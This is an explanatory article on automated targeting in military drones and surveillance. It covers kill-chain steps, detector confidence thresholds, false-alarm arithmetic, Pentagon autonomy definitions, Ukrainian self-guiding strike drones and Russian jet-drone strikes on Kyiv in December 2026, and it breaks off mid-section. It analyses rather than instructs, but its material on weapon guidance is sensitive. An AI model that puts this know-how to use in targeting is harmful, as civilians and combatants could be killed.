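# Automated tactical decisions in military drones and surveillance systems

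## Which steps of a targeting decision software can take

Automated tactical decisions are choices about one action in the field (what to watch, follow, stop or strike, and when) that software makes or prepares for a person to make. Armies and police forces run such software in drones, missiles, air defences, street cameras and the command platforms on which staff plan strikes. Most of it relies on machine vision, which picks objects out of images, and on machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules. Computers have helped military staffs make decisions since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), but the early programs followed decision trees that specialists wrote. Trained models can do things those programs could not, such as recognising a tank in live video. People disagree about how much of the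 decision to use force should be left to these models.

### The steps of one strike

The Russian Lancet-3 is a small winged drone that circles over an area and then dives on its target with an explosive charge. In combat footage from late January 2024, one locks on to an armoured vehicle, veers off at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists this among several reported glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode that winter.

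An attack involves a series of steps that soldiers call a "kill chain", also known as the targeting cycle: finding an object, identifying it, tracking it, approving an attack, striking, and checking the result. If the strike missed, the target goes back on the list and the cycle starts again. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that the US military eventually fielded weapons that automated every function in the kill chain.

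Finding targets used to depend on analysts watching screens, and there were never enough of them. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left information unused because nobody had time to review it. Software can now scan every frame of a video feed and mark whatever resembles a vehicle or a person.

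An analyst identified the object by comparing its shape, markings and behaviour with what else was known about the place. Software can label the object, and larger platforms combine that label with other evidence. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts. A label such as "truck" does not show who is driving the truck or whether the law allows an attack on it.

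Pilots also tracked targets manually, keeping them in view over a radio link. Jamming, which is radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation, can easily break that link. A drone with machine vision can store an image of the target and follow it as it moves, even without the link. The Lancet's software had taken over this step, but a person still had to pick out the vehicle because drones of that generation could not tell targets apart unaided. The footage does not show whether the image matching jumped to the debris or the steering failed, and Western experts doubted at the time how much of the Lancet's flight was automated at all.

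Approval is the step with the most legal weight. A commander judges what the target is worth and whom the strike might hurt, then gives or withholds the order. Software can shorten the work before the order by ranking the candidates. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* relays an unnamed US official's account that staff in the 2026 campaign against Iran gave a list of possible targets to a generative AI system, which ranked them for people to review. Software can also proceed without the order if its designers and commanders let it. The pace of that campaign shows why they might want to. Task & Purpose reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared under oath that US forces used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Many officers work in parallel, so this rate does not measure how long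 anyone spent on a single target, but it does suggest how much checking there was to do.

A pilot once flew the weapon all the way to the target. Software can now find the drone's position by comparing camera images with stored maps or satellite pictures (visual navigation) and steer it over the last stretch (terminal guidance). After the strike, someone studies new pictures to decide whether the target is destroyed, whether anyone else was hit and whether to strike again. Wood and colleagues include this damage assessment among the tasks that developers may hand to AI in autonomous aircraft. A Lancet drone destroys its own camera on impact, so another drone or a person has to check the result.

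Most systems automate more than one step. Software runs a decision loop when it repeatedly takes in sensor data, classifies it, and recommends or triggers an action. An error at the start of the loop carries through to the action unless someone intervenes.

### How a detector turns pixels into a target

Much of the loop depends on a detector, a trained model that marks objects in an image and gives each a label and a score. The model receives the image as a grid of pixels. Each pixel is three numbers in a colour picture, for the strength of red, green and blue, and one number in a thermal picture, for heat. The model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its first layers multiply small patches of the grid by sets of weights and add up the products, which gives high values wherever there is an edge or a corner. Later layers repeat the operation on the results of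 earlier ones, and their values rise for larger patterns, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The last layer produces a list of candidate objects, each with four numbers that define a box on the image and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for every label the developers included. A clean-up step then deletes boxes that mostly overlap a higher-scoring one.

The weights come from training. People draw boxes on thousands of images and name what is inside. A training program runs the model on each image, compares its boxes and labels with the human ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The finished model can identify a tank only by the patterns that separated tanks from everything else in those images. Snow, netting or an unfamiliar angle can change the pixels enough that the model misses a tank, and it can mistake a heap of scrap for one if the scrap fits the patterns.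 Recognition also gets harder with distance. A Ukrainian drone maker said in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, that the cameras on small piloted attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. At that range a vehicle covers only a few pixels of a wide-angle picture.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how much training is enough. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is little more than nine hours of film at cinema speed, and less than four at 60 frames a second. The conversion is a bit unfair, as they partly concede, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive film frames. Still, it shows that a large frame count is little evidence of adequate training, which depends on whether the images cover the conditions in which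 soldiers will fire the missile.

Someone has to set a detector's confidence threshold, the score above which the system treats a detection or match as real. With the threshold at 0.8, a blurred shape that scores 0.6 never appears on the operator's screen; at 0.5 it does. The scores of real targets and lookalikes overlap, because some missile launchers are half hidden under trees and score low, while some lorries look very like launchers and score high. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the system miss fewer launchers but raise more false alarms, which are incorrect detections or matches that it reports. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Only a better detector or better images can reduce both kinds of error at once.

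An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters when targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. Its detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 45 launchers and 199 other vehicles, so about 18% of its 244 flags are right. The table adds results for the same imaginary detector at two other thresholds.

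| Threshold | Launchers found (of 50) | Other vehicles flagged (of 9,950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Middle | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Low | 49 | 597 | 8% |

If a share *p* of all objects are targets, and the detector finds a share *r* of the targets and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flags that are right is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the example, *p* is only 0.005, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, and most flags are wrong. Over a depot where 50 of 100 vehicles are launchers, the same detector gives 45 true flags and one false one, so 98% are right. An accuracy figure from a test with many launchers is therefore a poor guide to a search over open country. The same arithmetic applies to a street camera that compares a whole crowd with a short list of wanted people.

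The usual remedy for false alarms is to have a person review the flags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful reviewer rejects 90% of the false flags and only 5% of the true ones. The reviewer then approves about 43 launchers and 20 other vehicles, so nearly a third of the approved targets are still wrong. A less careful reviewer would do worse, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a known reason to expect less care. Experimenters have studied this bias in military settings. It is probably weaker in a reviewer who sees four false alarms for every launcher, and so has reason to stay suspicious, than in one whose machine has been right 98 times out of 100.

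### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023). It covers any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that similar wordings have spread around the world, though no definition is universally accepted. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version drops "human". This changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, since President Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026 to produce an updated directive within 90 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

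Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it is meant to engage only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may still find and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in. A Lancet working as its makers intended is semi-autonomous by this definition, since a person picks the vehicle and the software pursues it.

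A specific group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank, so a drone that a crew sends to hit any tank of a given model in a given valley would be autonomous. The distinction is harder to apply when targets move. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis on the law and security site Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets.

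A decision support system finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves approval to a person, and it need not be attached to a weapon. The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a platform that only compiles a target list would seem to fall outside it. David Deptula, a retired US general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear enough as a legal line, but in practice the same software goes from supporting the kill chain to controlling it when a staff officer approves every recommendation.

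### Approval, veto and no person at all

Specialists distinguish three levels of human involvement in a system's decisions. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens. A human "on the loop" supervises while the system acts and can stop it. When the system acts with nobody watching, humans are "out of the loop". Just Security roughly matches approval to the semi-autonomous category in the Pentagon's directive, and supervision to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Pentagon still classes a supervised weapon as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input.

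Requiring an operator's approval differs from allowing only a veto in what happens when the operator does nothing. A tired or distracted operator who fails to respond holds up a strike that needs approval, but lets one go ahead if it is subject only to a veto. The operator also needs enough time to use a veto, and may have only seconds against an incoming missile.

The Pentagon may be moving from having people approve some strikes to having them supervise those strikes. In April 2026 it approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in the choice of targets, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an explainer on a software company's blog, makes the stronger claim that the commander goes from initiating strikes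 to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. The Pentagon did not publish the text when it approved it, so this stronger reading rests on press accounts. The older policy, Directive 3000.09, did not rule out supervision either. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", though many people, including some US officers, have believed that it requires a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an army colonel who said so in 2021 and says he was wrong.

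Weapons that need no person after launch have existed for decades. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could already detect and destroy enemy radars by itself, and according to Just Security it is arguably autonomous under the definition in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Land mines also go off without an operator, but the directive excludes them.

The same machine can move between these arrangements. The Altius drones of the US company Anduril can find and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023, as Just Security recounts, that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator must make the final call. So the company advertises supervision, but in practice the drone's users give approval. The arrangement can also change in mid-flight. Every armed drone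 that might lose its radio link needs a fallback rule for what the software does when it loses its link, its position or its assigned target. If the rule is to carry on towards the vehicle that the operator marked, a person has still selected the target, but if the rule is to look for another vehicle, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon when jamming triggers the rule.

### Why "AI" is too loose a word

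Wood and colleagues argue that debates about military technology should avoid the term "AI" where possible and name the specific system. The systems they survey include software that recommends targets, software that forecasts when aircraft need repair, and a tool the Pentagon uses to search its own regulations. These systems can fail in different ways, so an objection to one does not automatically apply to another. A face recognition system may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. A program that processes intercepted calls may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Repair forecasts can suffer because crashes often destroy the aircraft's data, which leaves the worst failures out of the training records.

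Among weapons, they distinguish systems that suggest targets to human operators, weapons with "last mile" autonomy that finish an attack within limits people have set, and aircraft that plan and carry out a whole mission. They worry mainly that people will leave a grave moral choice to the software that suggests targets. For last-mile weapons, they worry mostly about reliability.

Sources often use "AI" loosely. The Institute for the Study of War reserves the term for software that can choose targets and adapt by itself, so it described drones that lock on to a chosen vehicle as not fully AI-enabled. The Cheongeom missile's makers advertise a comparable ability, capturing a fixed target from its image, as artificial intelligence. A count of "AI weapons" based on these two descriptions would include the missile but not the drones.

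Wood and colleagues partly acknowledge a limit to the argument. They observe that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake, and that the difference lies in what people do with the output. The same detector could be used in a surveillance camera, to compile a target list, or in a missile. Given the same images and threshold, it would raise false alarms equally often in all three, but a false alarm would waste someone's time in one use and kill someone in another. It is therefore useful to name both the system and the step of the targeting cycle it performs.

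### The claim to test

*Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes the classical view that a weapon's danger comes from its hardware. Planners measured lethality by range, accuracy, payload and rate of fire, and assumed that people decided when and how to use the weapon. Popular worry about robots is similar when it focuses on the machine's body, especially a humanoid one.

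The amount of human judgment left in a targeting decision may depend more on which steps the software takes than on the shape of the machine. If so, a humanoid robot soldier that needs a person's approval for every shot leaves more to human judgment than a cheap quadcopter that picks its own targets, and a command platform with no physical body may leave less than either.

Hardware limits what any program can do. A small drone carries a poor camera and a weak processor, and a fast missile leaves its operators little time to think. With the Altius, orders and habit seem to have kept a person in the loop without any change to the machine, so the institution using the software may matter more than the software itself. The most useful evidence will come from cases where similar machines used different decision loops, or very different machines used similar ones, and where the record shows who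 chose the target and how long they had to choose it.

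## Ukrainian strike drones that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen

Ukrainian crews fly the same kind of small attack quadcopter with and without software that steers the last few hundred metres, which allows something close to a controlled comparison. Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show the nose camera's view and flies the drone into its target, where it explodes. On a drone with a guidance module, the pilot still finds the target but then hands the steering over to the software. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) that this kind of guidance is one of the most prominent uses of AI on the military market.

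### Why pilots lose the picture

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives a rare count of what goes wrong when drones lack self-steering software. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about did so in about 3%, and interference from other drones in at least another 3%.

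The link also tends to fail when the pilot needs it most, as the drone comes down to strike, because hills and buildings block the signal between the drone and a pilot up to 10 kilometres away. Jajcay's team sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way. This can work against a lorry, but it works poorly against a target as small as a doorway.

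According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment. Each jammer blocks signals within 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot can have a clear picture until the final approach. Larger stations cover much wider areas. Even a working link can delay the picture by two or three seconds, during which a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres.

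Drones can also avoid jamming by using a thin fibre-optic cable to connect to the pilot, who keeps the video feed and control until impact. Russia began using such drones in 2024. The cable can snag, though, and the drone cannot easily circle or double back. A 50-kilometre spool that once cost around $300 cost around $2,500 by May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, says in EMPR.media's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that the cable shortage is pushing units towards drones that guide themselves. His company would benefit from that shift, but the price rise makes his claim plausible.

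### One flight, decision by decision

A short-range flight usually starts with a request from a higher command, often about a target that another drone is already watching. The pilot flies by hand while a navigator follows the video and gives directions. Some drones carry VGI-9, one of the most common Ukrainian guidance systems. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot of such a drone can switch on a cruise mode that holds the height, speed and direction the pilot set until the drone has left the jammed area.

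For strikes 20 to 200 kilometres behind the front, planners use software to find a route around known radars and jammers, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. Because Russia jams or fakes satellite signals, the drone navigates by matching roads, rivers and the shape of the land to stored pictures. Between matches, the program can estimate movement from the way the ground shifts across successive frames. People have chosen the destination, and the navigation software only works out where the drone is. It can still get this wrong, and snow may confuse a program whose training included too little of it, as Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* points out.

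The operator chooses the target, and the drone then steers itself to it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that its reporters watched outside Kyiv. A pilot with the call sign Professor steered one of The Fourth Law's drones and picked out a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, Professor let go of the stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew to the car by itself. In combat, a pilot who sets the lock has identified the object, approved the attack and chosen the moment within a few seconds, sometimes from a grainy analogue picture.

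In the system The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, once the drone has locked onto a target, one program follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the view changes, so the software repeatedly judges which part of the new frame is still the target the pilot marked.

The Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module, can lock onto a target from up to 1,000 metres away and finish the attack after losing contact completely, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). When the link drops, the drone continues towards the vehicle a person has already marked, without any new decision, so it would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

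If the link survives, a VGI-9 pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards a weaker spot, such as thinner armour. Otherwise the software aims at the vehicle as a whole. Crews expect the drone to hit within what they call a reasonable radius, so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

Drones of different ranges divide this work differently.

| Drone | Who steers on the way | Who chooses the target | Who steers the last stretch |
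|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range FPV drone with a guidance module | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Mid-range fixed-wing drone | Operator, then software near the target | A person, according to the ministry, though software marks candidates | Software |
| Long-range Lyutyi drone | Partly software, on a route that staff planned | Staff, before launch | Mainly the operator |

The Lyutyi deep-strike drone reportedly carried out up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Software can fly parts of the long middle section of its flight, and a person does most of the steering at the end, which is nearly the reverse of how the FPV drone works. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, deep-strike drones spend too long over Russian cities and civilians for Ukraine to let software select their targets.

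The mid-range drones are harder to classify. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that an operator flies the drone to a designated square on the map, where onboard software takes over navigation and targeting. The software looks for military equipment and puts a tracking marker on anything it accepts as a valid target. In *Smart weapons*, a 2026 overview, the ministry also says that a human operator makes the final decision on selection and engagement. Both statements can be true if the operator confirms each marker before the drone dives. If the drone dives once the marker appears, without waiting for confirmation, the person has chosen only a square on the map and a type of target, and the drone is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Published descriptions of the Hornet, a mid-range drone used to hunt lorries up to 160 kilometres behind the front, call it semi-autonomous but don't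 specify whether an operator must confirm the target.

### How widely the software has spread

Self-guiding drones were first reported in this war in 2023, but Breaking Defense noted in 2024 that the technology was still unproven in battle. Viktor Sakharchuk, who heads the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, dates the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones to March 2024. By June interest had collapsed, he says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025), because a company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and soldiers set them up badly, saw them miss and stopped paying for them. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

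The Institute for the Study of War found little improvement in June 2025. It concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale and that both had put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told the institute that it was still "raw" and worked only moderately well on front-line drones. Terminal guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Crews struggled even to get quadcopters within range of a target, and the software had trouble following moving targets.

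Production grew quickly in the following months. The Fourth Law announced its module, TFL-1, in July 2025, although Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, a brigade commander, told dev.ua that his pilots had been using it since March. In September, Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV drone makers, began mass-producing drones with the module. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting on short-range drones to 2025. Its use on fixed-wing mid-range drones followed in 2026, and from that spring these drones were attacking Russian supply convoys. President Zelensky said in early May that the number of strikes at more than 20 kilometres had quadrupled since February, but he did not say how many relied on software for the final approach.

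In its 2026 figures, the ministry counts more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use against enemy targets and more than 200 companies producing AI-enabled drones. These figures count products and firms, so a system that one battalion is trying out counts as much as one in mass production. A better measure is the number of drones that leave the factory with guidance. DroneXL relays a report that tens of thousands of drones leave the factory with The Fourth Law's modules every month. That would be at least a couple of hundred thousand a year from one supplier, in a country that builds millions of FPV drones. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most front-line drones would have such guidance within six to nine months. The ministry still describes equipping every front-line drone with AI and computer vision software as a goal.

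The Institute's finding about scale was accurate at the time but is now out of date. In autumn 2025, the Kyiv Independent described guidance over the last stretch of flight as fairly standard on FPV drones. The Institute's findings about quality have held up longer. A pilot with the 110th Mechanized Brigade was still calling AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" in September 2025, and he too complained about moving vehicles.

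### What the hit rates measure

Makers and soldiers report large gains from the software. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. He told Litnarovych, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, that the gain was two to four times. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a report in the French newspaper Le Monde, says that the first ten launches in one unit's test of the module all hit.

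| Who gives the figure | Without the software | With the software | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay | 43% of sorties flown | No figure | His own count for one team |
| Front-line operators, to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure | Interviews |
| Military and company sources, to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Azhnyuk | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |
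| One front-line unit, via RBC-Ukraine | No figure | 10 hits in 10 launches | First test of the module |

None of these figures comes from a trial in which crews flew both versions against similar targets. CSIS summarises its interviews as a three- to fourfold improvement, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to eightfold increase. Ten hits out of ten is encouraging, but a drone that hits three times out of four would also achieve this in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

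How much software can improve the hit rate depends on the baseline. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43% of sorties, so even perfect software could not have quadrupled that rate. If he had included the missions his team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the figure would have been between 20% and 30%. He also counted a sortie as a success only if the charge exploded. In about 10% of sorties the drone arrived but the charge failed, so counting arrivals would have given 53%.

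His breakdown also gives a rough ceiling. If software had turned every sortie lost to jamming or interference into a hit, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to 80% (adding 31%, 3% and 3%), the same rate that Azhnyuk reports. To reach it, the module would have to save practically every drone that radio trouble brought down, or make up the difference by correcting pilots' mistakes. It cannot save a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen a target, because there is nothing to lock on to. This happens often enough to affect the hit rate. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone maker complained in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so crews had trouble keeping contact from launch.

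Pilots also choose when to use the lock. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that it is most useful when a target is already burning and clearly visible. In one operation in the Kharkiv region, his crews switched it on only after the first hit on a concealed vehicle. If crews save the software for easy targets, its hit rate will overstate how much it helps. From the evidence, I think the true gain is well above zero but below the makers' figures, and largest for inexperienced pilots who face heavy jamming close to the target.

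The decision to buy the module does not depend on the disputed figures. The maker says it adds 10 to 20% to the price of a drone. If the increase is 20%, a crew that used to hit its target 20% of the time breaks even at a hit rate of 24%, and any higher rate lowers the cost of each successful strike.

### Where a lock goes wrong

The Lancet that veered from an armoured vehicle into debris shows that the software may keep steering towards the wrong thing. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, and a shadow or a line of trees can change that patch beyond recognition. Azhnyuk says his newer software recognises the object itself, so it keeps tracking it through shade. This probably makes that error less common, but a program that looks for a lorry could still follow the wrong one when two pass close together. Volkov's crews found that the software had trouble with trees and could mistake puddles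 with a metallic shine for vehicles.

Both armies exploit such weaknesses. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse software that has learned the usual shapes. Inflatable tanks and fake guns are also common. The defence ministry says its systems can expose decoys by their geometry, surface texture and heat, but CSIS lists decoys among the problems that still defeat both algorithms and people. A lock offers little protection against decoys, because if one fools the pilot, the software will guide the drone to it.

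Rain can disrupt a self-steering drone by blurring its camera. During a test in western Ukraine that the Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred the lens of a D4 attack drone and sent it off course for some 20 minutes. The drone eventually found the practice car without its operators touching the controls. The test took place over an empty training field, but a drone that strayed for that long over a town would be a serious hazard.

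People still choose the targets because the software is unreliable at recognizing them. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says that software that can tell a tank from a person cannot tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. An interviewee told GZERO Media that a program once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave the decision to software.

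### The argument from survival

Ukrainian officials present automation as a way to keep their soldiers alive against a larger army. Saving service members' lives comes first among the aims that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence sets for its AI centre. "It's about our survival," Tsvok says of AI in the Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. Estimates usually put Russia's manpower advantage at about three to one. Alex Bornyakov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, argues that Russia can replace its dead with more people and that Ukraine neither can nor wants to fight that way.

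Russia's Rubicon drone unit makes a priority of killing Ukrainian drone crews, and automation could let those crews launch from farther away. The head of the drone software company Swarmer told Lawfare that automation already reduces their exposure to fire. Guidance also makes pilots easier to replace. A basic FPV course takes about five weeks and proficiency takes months, but CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less. Its interviewees said that one or two guided drones can do the work of eight or nine, which would mean fewer launches from positions the enemy may be watching.

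This is a strong case for terminal guidance, which counters jamming directly while a person still chooses the target. Terminal guidance does less to relieve the shortage of soldiers, because each drone still needs a pilot to fly it within sight of the target, and that pilot must be close enough for a radio link. Azhnyuk hopes to multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by a factor of 100, but he expects full autonomy to achieve that. The argument from survival therefore supports much more autonomy than these drones have. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, expects that argument to prevail anyway. He says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has, and that humanitarian law will always clash with that to some extent.

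### What a pilot cannot take back

CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop because operators can override the autonomous functions. But they need a link to the drone to do so, and crews install this software for moments when they have no link. At 80 km/h, the top speed that Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives for The Fourth Law's own drone, a drone flies the last 500 metres in about 22 seconds, or 1,000 metres in about 45 if it locks on from that distance. In that time a soldier may surrender or an ambulance may pull up beside the target, and a pilot without a link will not see it and could not stop the strike.

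Defenders can reply that nobody can recall a mortar shell either. An FPV pilot who loses the signal and lets momentum carry the drone has no more control than one who has set a lock. But a shell lands near where its crew aimed it, whereas a guided drone follows its target. If the marked lorry turns into a village street, the drone turns too, and the pilot's judgement about who was nearby no longer applies. The loss of control is small when the target is a gun in an open field and much larger when it is a vehicle heading towards houses, so a careful commander would want different rules for the two cases.

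Hoskins objects more broadly, calling the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. This objection has limited force when a pilot found the target unaided, because the software had not suggested a target, but it is much stronger for the mid-range drones, whose software marks candidate targets first.

The human role in these decisions may also be less secure than official statements suggest. GZERO Media's interviewee described human confirmation as more a safety measure than an ethical one, and a safeguard against recognition errors becomes less necessary as recognition improves. The Fourth Law's second module, launched in 2025, already lets software choose when to release a bomb on a target the operator has marked. The third step in the company's published plan is autonomous search and destroy. The defence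 ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation, but a Ukrainian drone engineer has said that ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to any operator.

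## Russian attack drones that find targets on board: Kyiv, December 2026

Russian jet-powered drones struck Kyiv in daylight on 2 and 3 December 2026, and an adviser to Ukraine's president said that the drones' own guidance systems had determined where they hit. If the adviser is right, some of the drones hit buildings that nobody in Russia had seen or specified as targets, whereas a Ukrainian pilot who locks a drone onto a vehicle has at least seen that vehicle on a screen.

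### The strikes and the counts

Russia launched 35 jet-powered attack drones during the day on 2 December, almost all of them at Kyiv, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures in Heins (2026), *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10*. Most appeared to be Geran-5s. Geran is the Russian name for a family that began with the Iranian Shahed, a propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to a set of coordinates and explodes on impact. Ukrainians still call the whole family Shaheds, although the Geran-5 flies much like a cruise missile. Air defence crews shot down many of the jets before they reached the city. Slower drones are easier to stop. Air Force data in Vivdych (2026), *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*, suggest that for three nights running the defenders had stopped a smaller share of the jets than of the slower drones.

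Drones and drone debris fell across Kyiv. One drone killed three people at an infrastructure site in the Dniprovskyi district, and another set fire to a residential building in Solomianskyi. Debris killed two people in Holosiivskyi. At around 4 p.m. cars were burning in the old centre, where the attack damaged the National Opera and the German embassy. The dead included a musician from the opera's orchestra, a university employee who was at work, and a 16-year-old girl.

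At about 8.50 the next morning, a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre above a metro station in the northern district of Obolon. No air raid alert was in force, according to *Russia bombards Kyiv with drones on third day of terror* (Rannou, 2026). The shops had not yet opened (ABC News, *4 killed, 23 injured in Russian drone attacks on Kyiv*, 2026). An early report, *Russian strike on Kyiv shopping mall kills four* (The Straits Times, 2026), called the weapon a missile, which is an easy mistake to make with a jet drone. Another strike landed behind a second shopping centre in Obolon at about 11 a.m. Drones also hit an uninhabited 25-storey building and, in mid-afternoon, a car park near a shopping centre.

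The casualty figures rose as rescuers worked, so each one needs its time.

| Time of the count | What it covers | Dead | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December, early evening | Kyiv, 2 December | 9 | 47 |
| 2 December, late evening | Kyiv, 2 December | 9 | 59 |
| 3 December, 1 p.m. | Kyiv, both days | 13 | 96 |
| 3 December, evening | Kyiv, 3 December | 5 | 36 |
| 3 December, evening | Kyiv and its region, 3 December | 6 | 53 |

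The early-evening figures come from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), and the late-evening ones come from the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, as Heins quotes him. Heins also gives a total of ten dead, one more than the mayor's. The combined count for the two days comes from a news digest, h.ua's *Київ оголосив 4 грудня День жалоби через масовані атаки 2–3 грудня* (2026), and the mayor's website confirms the 13 deaths. Rannou gives the figures for the evening of 3 December. Nine deaths on the first day and five on the second add up to 14 in the city. A daytime attack on 1 December had already killed five people.

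### What happened to the signals

The adviser is Serhii Beskrestnov, widely known by his call sign, Flash. He advises President Zelensky on defence technology and published his explanation on 2 December, while crews were still putting out fires.

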